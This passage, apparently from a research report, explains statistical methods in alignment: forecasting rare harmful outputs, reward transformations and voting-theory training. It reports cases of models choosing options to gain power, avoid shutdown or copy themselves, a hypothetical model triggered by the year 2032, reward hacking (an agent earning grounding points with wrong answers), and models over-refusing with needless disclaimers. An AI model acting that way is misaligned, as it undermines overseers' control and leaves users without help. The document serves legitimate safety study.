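The Gumbel-tail method also underestimated the worst query less often, 34% of the time against 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so both methods were biased. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the Gumbel-tail method's error by 0.68, but the baseline's by only 0.08.

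For these results, the researchers usually measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing a key fact, which can be computed from the model's output probabilities in a single pass. This shortcut leaves out the many other ways a model could word the same fact. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a key word. The forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst test query was the worst possible gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of three. The method thus did well on the more realistic measure, though over a shorter extrapolation and on behaviour that was less rare.

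The experiment on misaligned choices used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model for a particular application. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option would increase its power, avoid a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. For single questions, the average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Forecasts are most useful when no prompt in the test has yet made the bad option the more likely choice. In those cases the gap narrowed, with average errors of 0.14 for the forecast and 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

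Jones and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts could help people who use one model to search for another's weaknesses choose between many cheap queries from a small model and fewer, better ones from a large model. The forecasts were right about the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. Their accuracy was 79% when the options differed by a factor of more than 100.

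In all these experiments, the simulated period of use had at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Forecasting from a thousand queries to a billion means extending the same ten-point line to a million times as many queries, and nobody has checked a forecast that far out.

### Where the straight line fails

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Developers can approximate the distribution of real queries with past traffic or a small trial release, but users change their habits and attackers adapt to the model. In *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, warned that rare failures can become much likelier when the inputs change, and gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Today's traffic might contain no query that reveals such a model's later behaviour,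 so the ten highest scores would not help predict it.

The forecast can fail even when the distribution stays the same. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) considers a case where one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred. The line would then describe only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast would be too low.

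They also found underestimates on real data. Using prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with a chatbot, they measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of only 2,050.

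This result is more worrying than the 34% in the original study. One possible explanation is that Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a substance from a single instruction, so the queries were probably much more alike than those of real users. Pernice and Aranguri raise a related doubt in their post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggesting that the regular pattern may reflect how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a dataset more than it reflects the model's own range of answers. If so, a developer would need to check the line again for every new source of queries.

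Schwarzer and Niekum also found that the fitting rule biases forecasts in the other direction. The rule treats the highest of 1,000 scores as if it marked the one-in-1,001 level exactly. On a logarithmic scale, that score is on average rarer than one in 1,001, so the fitted line rises too fast and the forecast tends to be too high. This may partly explain why the 2025 forecasts underestimated the truth only about a third of the time. A different rule for placing the points can remove the average bias, but not the noise from using so few points.

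Their own remedy is to change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small and a large part, used the small part to forecast the highest scores in the large one, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. They blocked any adjustment that would have improved the forecast by raising a risk score. On new inputs, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model must keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple simulated world with traps. On the toxic prompts, the typical reduction was a factor of 3.3. The approach is promising, but the largest gains came in settings the researchers had built for the purpose.

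### Better estimates for single queries

The Gumbel-tail method depends on accurate elicitation probabilities, which take a lot of compute to measure by repeated sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues proposed a method that needs less compute. It counts harmful answers regardless of their wording and uses a second model to judge which ones are harmful.

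They used importance sampling, an old technique for estimating the chance of rare events. First they made an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity in a direction associated with refusal. They sampled answers from this version, in which harmful answers are common, and weighted each harmful answer by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version)

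The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer with probability 0.2 and the original gives it with probability 0.00002, each appearance of that answer gets a weight of 0.00002 / 0.2 = 0.0001. The estimate becomes noisy if the two versions differ too much, so the researchers looked for a mixture of the two that kept the noise low.

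The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have about a 5% chance of containing an answer that rare.

Angell and colleagues also showed that testing a model once per request can miss most of the requests it will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave five open models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no tricks to get around refusals. Llama 3.1 8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but over 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The figures for Olmo 3 7B were 0.3% and 17.9%.

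Rewording a request without changing its meaning also made a large difference to the chance of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model rephrase each request 25 times. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst rephrasing. A developer who tests only one wording per request could therefore miss most of the risk and fit the line to misleadingly low scores.

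They then used estimates from 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was easier than the task in the 2025 study because the second group was only about twice the size of the first, and a random split would normally put versions of the same request in both. They used the observed distribution directly, without extending a line beyond it, so their work does not test the central assumption of the Gumbel-tail method, though it does provide better inputs for that method.

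Other researchers have proposed ways to get these inputs. Pernice and Aranguri, from MIT and Goodfire, measured failure rates in blends of a model and a less safe variant, then extrapolated to the original. On a 4-billion-parameter model, their method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and did better than importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a technique from particle simulation and suggests that its estimates could be used as inputs to the 2025 forecasts.

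Most of these techniques need access to a model's internals, or at least its output probabilities, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses only the models' answers to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long output. The estimates apply to artificially generated prompts, not to real use.

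### Collaboration without a lab post

William Fithian was the statistician among the 2025 study's ten authors. Jones and colleagues list Fithian under UC Berkeley alone, as does JSM 2025's *William Fithian* page, from the programme of a large statistics conference that August. Nguyen, a doctoral student in Berkeley's statistics department, names Fithian as an adviser. Fithian appears to have been an outside collaborator, with no public sign of a post at a lab, though a byline would not necessarily reveal paid consulting. Eight of the other authors, including Grosse, are listed under Anthropic. Grosse had a joint appointment with Toronto, which the paper does not mention.

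The connection may have come through Berkeley, though this is not documented. The Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jones* page describes the study's first author as a doctoral student there under Jacob Steinhardt. Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt* page places Steinhardt in the statistics department, where Fithian also advises students.

Anthropic thus used extreme value theory in its research without needing to employ the statistician. The byline does not show whether Fithian or someone at Anthropic proposed using the theory, which is in textbooks anyway. Outsiders could not easily have obtained Claude's base models, its exact output probabilities or a version that does not refuse requests. Anthropic's full-time staff could supply all of these to a co-author, so it is hard to find anything in this case that required a dual post.

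People outside the frontier labs were also the first to take up the general problem. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, estimated probabilities too small to measure by random sampling, though only for small models and precisely specified inputs. University researchers did much of the later testing, using open models. Angell and colleagues, at New York University and Columbia, had a grant from the UK's AI Security Institute.

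The study clearly changed what other researchers measure, but its effect on the labs' own testing is uncertain. Anthropic presented the method as a tool for developers but mentioned no release decision that had relied on it. OpenAI has a different method, deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations resembling real use. Eshra and colleagues point out that deployment simulation loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough, the case the Gumbel-tail method was designed for.

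## Combining reward scores with probability theory at Chicago and Google DeepMind

Victor Veitch, a statistician at the University of Chicago, worked on the reward scores that developers train a model to increase. Developers often want to raise several scores at once, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and they usually add them up. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), Veitch and six co-authors used elementary probability theory to work out what is wrong with adding the scores and to derive a replacement.

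Veitch announced in April 2020 that he would work at Google as a research scientist until his professorship began the following January. He still had a post there in 2023, when the University of Chicago's *Victor Veitch* page listed him as an assistant professor of statistics and data science and a research scientist at Google Cambridge. The job title suggests employment rather than consulting, but neither that page nor the 2024 paper gives his hours. The paper lists him under both Chicago and Google DeepMind, and co-author Sanmi Koyejo under both Stanford and Google DeepMind. The first author, Zihao Wang, was a Chicago student who did the work as an intern at Google DeepMind, and the other four co-authors worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research.

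### What the scores leave open

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on score differences, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to one request and subtracting 5 from the score of every answer to another would not make a reward model fit people's choices any worse. Any increasing transformation of the scores keeps the ranking of the answers the same, but training also depends on the size of the scores. Developers therefore have to choose a transformation, even if they choose to keep the raw scores.

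Wang and colleagues argued that it is a poor one. If people prefer one answer to a decent reference answer 99% of the time, and another answer 99.9% of the time, few readers would notice the difference between the two. Yet their raw scores differ by 2.3, and if the penalty strength β is 1, ideal training makes the second answer ten times more likely, relative to the first, than it was before. The reward model probably can't distinguish such good answers reliably, so much of this shift would reflect its errors. This leads to reward hacking, in which a model's score rises but its answers don't improve.

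Adding two raw scores makes matters worse, because a large surplus on one property can make up for a failure on the other.

### Deriving the transformed score

Wang and colleagues started by stating the aim of training as a probability. Let G be 1 if answer y to request x is good, and 0 if it isn't. The trained model should give the answers that the starting model π₀ would give, on condition that they are good. By Bayes' rule, this means

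π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · P(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the exponent 1/β sets how strongly training favours good answers. RLHF penalises movement away from π₀, and for any score u its ideal solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(u(x, y)/β)

The two expressions agree if u is the logarithm of P(G = 1 | x, y). The right score to train on is therefore the log-probability that the answer is good.

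To calculate it, they needed a definition of "good". They called an answer good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. If the reference has score r_ref, the Bradley–Terry model puts the chance of this at σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function. This gives

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

which they called the log-sigmoid-centred transformation. Subtracting the reference score also removes the arbitrary constant for each request.

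With several properties, the aim is an answer that is good on all of them. If the judgements are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

u = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂,ref) + …

Developers can add up the scores if they transform them first. The table compares two answers whose untransformed scores have the same sum.

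| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, relative to the reference | 2 | 6 |
| Harmlessness, relative to the reference | 2 | −2 |
| Plain sum | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of being good on helpfulness | 88% | 99.8% |
| Chance of being good on harmlessness | 88% | 12% |
| Chance of being good on both | 78% | 12% |
| Transformed sum | −0.25 | −2.13 |

With β = 1, training on the plain sum does not change the relative probability of A and B, while training on the transformed sum makes A about 6.5 times likelier relative to B. The results differ because a raw score measures odds, which can grow without limit, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1. Answer B's odds of being helpful are about 400 to 1, which is enough in the plain sum to offset odds of about 7 to 1 against its being harmless.

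The transformation also changes how much further improvements add to the sum. One more point of harmlessness would raise B's transformed sum by 0.81, compared with only 0.002 for one more point of helpfulness. Raising an already high score therefore adds little, which is useful because reward models are least reliable at high scores.

The developer still has to choose the references. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers to each request from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores. They used lower references when combining the two properties. A lower reference makes a property's score level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other property. Choosing references therefore replaces choosing the weights in a weighted sum, and developers still have to decide how much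 each property matters.

### The 2024 experiments

The team tested the formula on PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model. They used two public datasets from Anthropic in which people had compared replies for helpfulness (44,000 comparisons) or harmlessness (42,000). They trained a reward model of 220 million parameters on half of each dataset and kept the other half for RLHF.

They first trained on one property at a time. To judge the results, they used a much larger reward model, not used in RLHF, to check whether the new answers scored above a high percentile of the starting model's answers. They also had a larger PaLM 2 model compare the new answers with the old ones directly. On both measures, the transformed scores gave better results than the raw scores at every distance from the starting model. But all the judges were models, and the larger reward model was trained on the same human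 comparisons as the small ones, so it may have shared some of their errors.

Two shortcuts provided more direct evidence on reward hacking. Models trained on raw helpfulness scores wrote many of their answers as lists. Models trained on raw harmlessness scores often told people to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer, and gave similar replies to different questions. The transformation substantially reduced both patterns. It also led to fewer answers with very low or suspiciously high scores.

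Neither half of the transformation helped by itself. Subtracting the reference score alone shifts the scores of all answers to a request equally, so it cannot change the ideal solution. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference score did worse than using the raw scores.

When they combined helpfulness and harmlessness, an answer counted as a win only if it scored above the starting model's median on both. The baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores, for which they tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best. The transformed sum clearly beat this baseline, including when they skipped RLHF and picked the best of up to 191 answers from the starting model. Picking from the starting model's answers leaves little room for reward hacking, so this gain probably came from favouring balanced answers. The gap became much larger when RLHF moved the model further from its starting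 point. Training on the plain sum pushed harmlessness scores very high, and the model then exploited the helpfulness reward model even more to keep its helpfulness score up.

The derivation needed no computing power, and the data were public. Google supplied the PaLM models, the internship, and colleagues who had already studied reward hacking. Outsiders later ran similar tests on small open models, so the Google post probably mattered more for getting the work done in 2024 than for making it possible.

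### The independence assumption

Wang and colleagues assumed only that, for a given request and answer, the judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent. The two properties can still be related in general, and helpful answers may well be more harmful on average. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the combined probability cannot be calculated from separate scores without some such assumption.

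The assumption of independence can easily fail. If half of all people would call an answer helpful and half would call it harmless, the formula gives a 25% chance that a person would call it both. The true figure is 50% if the two halves are the same people and zero if they don't overlap.

Whether this matters depends on the scores. In the table above, Answer A's chance of being good on both properties is between 76% and 88% whatever the link between the judgements, and B's is always about 12%, so A ranks higher regardless. With middling scores, the link can change the ranking. An answer with scores of 0 and 0 could have a combined chance anywhere from zero to 50%, while one with scores of 6 and −1 has about 27%. The second answer ranks slightly higher if the judgements are independent, but a strong positive link would reverse the order.

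Some evidence suggests that the product is a reasonable approximation. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which is about estimating whether an AI agent's work is correct rather than about rewards, also multiplies probabilities whose independence is doubtful. On one benchmark, the product gave more accurate estimates than the other rules tested, including one that takes the lowest combined probability consistent with the separate ones. *MIRO* (2025), on image generation, also assumes independence, but for reward models that each evaluate a distinct aspect of quality. Helpfulness and harmlessness might be distinct in this way, but accuracy and good use of evidence probably aren't.

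Developers often score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria, and add up the weighted results. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, objected that some criteria should count only if another one holds. For example, an answer should get less credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong, and it should lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer only if it gives clinical advice. Lv and colleagues put these dependencies into a graph and reduced the score of any criterion whose precondition probably failed. Across three benchmarks and two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this improved on the plain weighted sum by up to 15.5% in relative terms.

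They were criticising the weighted sum. The log-sigmoid version already avoids part of the problem, because failing one criterion pulls the total down however well an answer does on the others. But it doesn't handle the disclaimer case, because a rule that requires success on every property would penalise the many answers that don't need a disclaimer.

### Later transformations

Researchers have kept the idea of transforming scores but have mostly replaced the log-sigmoid. Three of the 2024 co-authors also worked on *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which replaces each answer's score with the share of the starting model's answers that it beats. This number depends only on the ranking, so it stays the same under any order-preserving transformation. The researchers then adjust it for how the model will be used, for example by emphasising the top answers if a system will generate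 several and show only the best. This raised win rates in such uses by up to 3% to 8% over existing methods. However, they optimised one property at a time, so their work does not show how to combine several.

Nagpal also co-wrote *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025). It applies two common assumptions from economics, that each extra unit of a good adds less to a person's welfare and that a severe shortage greatly reduces it. The team used a logarithm for harmlessness scores above a threshold and doubled the penalty below it. An AI judge rated the resulting version of Gemma 2B, a small open model, more harmless than one trained on a plain sum of scores in 75% of the comparisons that were not ties, with helpfulness about the same. The model trained on the plain sum gave some absurd answers,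 such as wishing the user a great day and adding that it was not a doctor when asked about hot dog toppings.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues called their fixed threshold more principled and scalable than a separate reference for each request. This claim is hard to reconcile with the 2024 finding that a fixed reference of zero made the log-sigmoid worse than raw scores. They compared their method only with the plain sum, so the disagreement remains unresolved. Their method was also sensitive to its settings. Without the doubled penalty, the model gave so many evasive answers that it won only 7% of the helpfulness comparisons, excluding ties.

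The most direct outside test was less favourable to the log-sigmoid. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) kept the reference but dropped the logarithm, training on σ(r − r_ref). They trained Gemma2-2B with a single score for general quality and had another model compare its answers with the starting model's, correcting for length. Training on raw scores cut the win rate to 0.1%. The win rate was 70.8% with the plain sigmoid and 47.6% with the log-sigmoid, which avoided most of the collapse but left the model no better than before RLHF.

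Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should be bounded, and the log-sigmoid has no lower limit. But the plain sigmoid gives up the pressure to improve the worst answers, which Wang and colleagues valued. For an answer 4 points below the reference, one more point adds 0.97 to the log-sigmoid and 0.03 to the sigmoid. Losing that pressure may matter more for safety than for general quality. The test did not cover combined scores.

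Some recent work changes the training algorithm instead. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares several answers to the same request and normalises their total rewards. *GDPO* (2026) points out that different combinations of rewards can then get the same value, and normalises each reward separately. *CorrGRPO* (2026) also accounts for correlations between the rewards. Even when rewards are on a comparable scale, a surplus on one can still hide a failure on another.

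### Use by AI companies

No frontier lab seems to have reported training a released model with the log-sigmoid transformation. OpenAI has used something close to it. For GPT-5, according to Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the company scored each answer to a safety-related request from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, h, and for safety, s, and trained on the product

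r = h · s

A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a useless refusal gets little, however safe it is. If h and s were independent probabilities, their product would be the probability that the answer is both helpful and safe, and the logarithm of that product would be the 2024 formula. But OpenAI's h and s are grades, with intermediate safety values for minor violations, and OpenAI trained on the product itself, which cannot fall below zero. Its paper does not cite Wang and colleagues, so OpenAI may well have found the rule independently.

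GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than the earlier model o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 on malicious ones. In a controlled comparison between two otherwise similar models, human reviewers rated 90% of the new method's answers safe, against 87% for training based on refusals. They found the new method's answers more helpful in 53% of cases and the other model's in 30%. Yuan and colleagues changed several things together, including the example answers used in training, and did not compare multiplying the scores with adding them. Their results therefore support the approach as a whole but can't show how much the multiplication contributed.

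*SAIL-RL* (2025), on models that handle images as well as text, does make that comparison. Multiplying the rewards for the model's reasoning and its final answer gave scores 2.3 to 3.3 points higher than averaging them did on three benchmarks. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) also trains towards the product of safety and helpfulness.

Other developers avoid combining the two scores or still add them up. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety and assigned each general request to one category or the other. *What Broke & Why*, a November 2026 account by practitioners, describes an agent trained on a weighted sum of rewards for correct answers and for grounding them in evidence, minus several penalties. The sum worked better than rewarding correctness alone, but the agent could earn the grounding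 points with a wrong answer and learned to exploit this.

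## Voting theory at Waterloo, Oxford and Google DeepMind

People who compare answers for RLHF often disagree, and training has to turn their choices into a single model. Social choice theory, a field of economics, has studied rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision since the eighteenth century. Kate Larson and Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero, who were each affiliated with both a university and Google DeepMind, used it to argue that standard RLHF already applies a voting rule and that a different rule would be better.

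Larson's curriculum vitae lists her as a professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo in Canada since 2017 and a research scientist at Google DeepMind since 2019, but does not show how she divides her time. Maura-Rivero was a doctoral student in economics at the London School of Economics (LSE). *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives Maura-Rivero's affiliations as the LSE and Google DeepMind, but does not specify the kind of post at DeepMind. The thesis, *Essays in Economic Theory and AI* (2025), puts Maura-Rivero's share of the work on that paper at 90%. It also contains the work on logarithmic harmlessness scores.

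### What a reward model does with disagreement

Suppose 100 people rank three answers to a political question. Fifty-one rank A first, B second and C last, while the other 49 rank B first, C second and A last. In a majority vote between two answers, A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, and B beats C unanimously.

If a lab fits the Bradley–Terry model to many comparisons from these people, with each pair compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C.

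| Pair | Actual share | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer B to A | 49% | 67% |
| Prefer A to C | 51% | 69% |
| Prefer B to C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model predicts that two-thirds of people prefer B to A, although most actually prefer A. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, ideal RLHF would then increase B's probability relative to A's about 1,200-fold.

The reason lies in how the fitting works. Let p(a, b) be the share of people who prefer a to b, and r(a) the score of a. At the best-fitting scores, a small change in any one score no longer improves the fit, which means that for every answer a

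Σ_b [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b)] = 0

The sum runs over all the other answers, and σ is the sigmoid function. Each answer's predicted wins therefore add up to the same total as its actual wins. For A, 0.33 + 0.69 equals 0.51 + 0.51, and for B, 0.67 + 0.82 equals 0.49 + 1. Predicted wins rise with the score, so the answer with the most actual wins gets the highest score.

Ranking options by total wins is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Here B gets 149 points, A 102 and C 49. Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out the connection to RLHF in 2024, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues built their argument on it. RLHF's ranking matches the Borda count exactly only if people compare all pairs equally often, which real datasets don't guarantee.

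B scores higher than A only because the data includes C, an answer that everybody thinks is worse than B. Without C, A would score higher. A developer who samples answers from a model to build a dataset has little control over which extra answers like C turn up.

### The maximal lottery

Maura-Rivero and colleagues proposed replacing the Borda count with the maximal lottery, a rule that Germain Kreweras described in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in the 1980s. It can choose at random. For two options a and b, let the margin M(a, b) be the share of people who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a. A lottery π gives each option a probability, and it is maximal if

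Σ_a Σ_b π(a) · M(a, b) · π′(b) ≥ 0 for every other lottery π′

In other words, if someone draws one option from π and one from π′ and asks a random person to choose between them, the option from π wins at least as often as it loses. A maximal lottery is therefore an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game where each player picks an option and the payoff is the margin.

An option that beats every other in a majority vote is called a Condorcet winner. If there is one, the maximal lottery always picks it, so in the example it picks A.

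Sometimes there is no such option. Suppose four of nine people rank A, B, C in that order, two rank B, C, A and three rank C, A, B. Then A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 1/3, B with 1/9 and C with 5/9. C gets so much because the lottery must break even against an opponent who always picks A. B loses to A by five votes and C beats A by only one, so C must be five times as likely as B.

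Language models already choose their words partly at random, so choosing at random may seem less odd for them than for an election. The rule also has theoretical support. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no deterministic method of ranking three or more options can meet a short list of mild conditions, such as having no dictator and ignoring irrelevant options. Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt showed in 2020 that exactly one method meets versions of these conditions once lotteries are allowed, under some assumptions about how people compare lotteries. That method ranks the maximal lottery first.

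### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to write down the margins and solve the game directly. But a team at Google DeepMind had already published a training method, Nash learning from human feedback, that turned out to aim at the same solution. Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It drops the reward model and trains a preference model, which takes in two answers and estimates the probability P(a ≻ b) that a person prefers a to b. The language model then looks for

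max over π, min over π′, of Σ_a Σ_b π(a) · P(a ≻ b) · π′(b)

This is the way of answering that wins as often as possible against its most dangerous opponent.

The theorem in the *Jackpot!* paper is that the solution is a maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent count as half a vote for each side. The proof needs only a few lines. Let N(a, b) be the share of people who prefer a to b, and E(a, b) the share who are indifferent. Everyone else prefers b, so

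N(b, a) = 1 − N(a, b) − E(a, b)

and the margin is

M(a, b) = N(a, b) − N(b, a) = 2 · [N(a, b) + ½E(a, b)] − 1

The expression in square brackets is the objective of Nash learning with the half-votes included. Averaging over any two lotteries leaves the −1 unchanged, because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1. The two games therefore differ only by a factor of 2 and a constant, so the same lottery is best in both. Annotators often have to choose even when they are indifferent. If they then choose at random, the half-votes are already in the data.

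The mathematics is simple, but it lets developers apply decades of results about maximal lotteries to an algorithm they can run. It describes an ideal case, because practical Nash learning, like RLHF, includes a penalty of strength τ for moving away from the starting model. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, showed that the outcomes approach maximal lotteries as τ shrinks towards zero. By then Maura-Rivero had moved to Oxford's computer science department.

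### The colour experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They asked it for its favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 comparisons from an invented population, using RLHF for one copy and self-play preference optimisation for another. In the second method, a relative of Nash learning, the model samples several answers and learns to favour those that would beat the rest.

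| Invented population | RLHF | Self-play method |
|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red | Blue |
| The same five people, without green | Blue | Blue |
| Three people whose rankings form a cycle | Green | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first two rows show the colours that the models chose almost every time. Three of the five people ranked blue first, but RLHF chose it only when green was not an option. When the preferences formed a cycle, RLHF settled on one colour for no good reason.

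These results confirm the theory under favourable conditions. The experiment used a single question with one-word answers, and the self-play method looked up the population's preferences instead of learning a model of them. Training did not penalise either copy for moving away from its starting point. The researchers also had to make 10% of each batch random colours so that the self-play copy would keep exploring. Maura Rivero acknowledges that the method learned much more slowly than RLHF and may be impractical for large models, and recommends faster algorithms with the same aim.

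The thesis also predicts that the two approaches will give similar results when judging which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful, because people mostly agree on that. They should differ more on questions about politics and culture, but the thesis leaves that comparison to future work. In earlier experiments, Munos and colleagues found that Nash learning beat RLHF at summarising texts, but they used a language model as the judge and did not separate out the effect of disagreement.

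### Objections to majority rule

In the first example, the maximal lottery always picks A, which 49 of the 100 people like least. The Borda count picks B, which everyone ranks first or second. Many people would call B the better answer, especially if a model will give all 100 people the same one. The example that shows RLHF overriding a majority could therefore also be used to argue for RLHF.

Maura Rivero accepts the force of this objection, calling it the tyranny of the majority, and suggests instead choosing the policy that is best for whoever it serves worst, an idea based on the philosopher John Rawls. That would require knowing how satisfied each person is, not just which answer they prefer. If the 51 barely care and the 49 care a great deal, B is better on almost any view of welfare, but the rankings would be the same if the 51 cared a great deal and the 49 barely cared.

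Someone who cares about total welfare may still have a reason to use the maximal lottery. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a sense in which it is optimal when the only input is anonymous pairwise choices, judged by how much welfare it can lose in the worst case. This result does not establish how well the rule does in typical cases.

The penalty in practical Nash learning softens the result, but only for near ties. According to a formula that Holliday and colleagues use, each answer's final probability is proportional to

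π₀(x) · exp(m(x)/2τ)

where π₀ is the starting model and m(x) is the answer's average margin against answers from the trained model. Munos and colleagues reported results with τ at 0.008. If the starting model gives all three answers the same probability, a 51–49 split then leads to A about 78% of the time and B about 22%. With a 55–45 split, A's share is already 99.6%.

A related problem is that when the population consists of distinct groups, a small change in who votes can greatly change the result. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied using maximal lotteries to compare AI models rather than train them. In their example, English speakers prefer model 1 to both rivals. Spanish speakers have cyclic preferences, and 80% of them prefer model 3 to model 1. If 51% of the votes come from English speakers, the lottery picks model 1 every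 time. If their share falls to 49%, model 1's probability drops to about 50% and model 3 gets nearly all the rest.

They found the same weakness in votes from LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers. The maximal lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on average, even though it did much worse with speakers of some languages. For the five pairs of models that divided people most, two language groups drawn at random disagreed about which model was better 42% to 47% of the time.

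They propose a robust lottery, which maximises the worst result over a range of plausible mixtures of groups. With the widest range, the lottery divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. The win rate rose for the worst-served group and fell modestly for the best-served groups. This method is close to the Rawlsian idea, but it requires only a decision about which groups count, not a measure of satisfaction. That decision could be contentious, since LMArena's data identify people only by language.

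Holliday and colleagues raised a different kind of objection, that Nash learning can make an answer less likely when one voter moves it up in their ranking and nothing else changes. This can happen unless τ is at least 3/8, or 1/8 if every voter ranks all the answers without ties. Both values are far above those that Munos and colleagues used. In one case built from real rankings and a real model's probabilities, moving an answer up cut its probability from 59% to 45%.

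They looked for such failures in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with 1,399 sets of rankings from about 17 people each. Among the sets in which one voter could make a noticeable difference, about 5% showed the failure at τ = 0.01, and none did at τ = 0.1. Training order was a more common problem. In 18% to 21% of all the sets, splitting the voters into two groups and training on one after the other could give noticeably different results depending on which group came first. Labs often train in stages, so this might matter more in practice.

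Bradley–Terry methods can fail too. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, never breaks the first rule, and the order of training makes no difference. But in one case, adding a voter who ranked an answer first cut its probability from 87% to 27%. Holliday and colleagues do not conclude that developers should reject either method, but they question one theoretical argument for the maximal lottery, a set of conditions that Brandl, Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig used in 2016 to single it out. They write that those conditions are not clearly more compelling than the one that Nash learning breaks.

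### Ranking AI agents by vote

Larson had worked on maximal lotteries before the *Jackpot!* paper, for a different purpose. Developers often want one overall ranking of AI agents tested on many tasks. Averaging the scores makes little sense if one task is scored in video game points and another in correct answers. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) proposed treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents. This framework, Voting-as-Evaluation, uses only the order of the agents on each task, so the scores don't need a common scale. The evaluator can still give some tasks more votes than others.

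The usual alternative is Elo, a rating system from chess. It predicts that player i beats player j with probability

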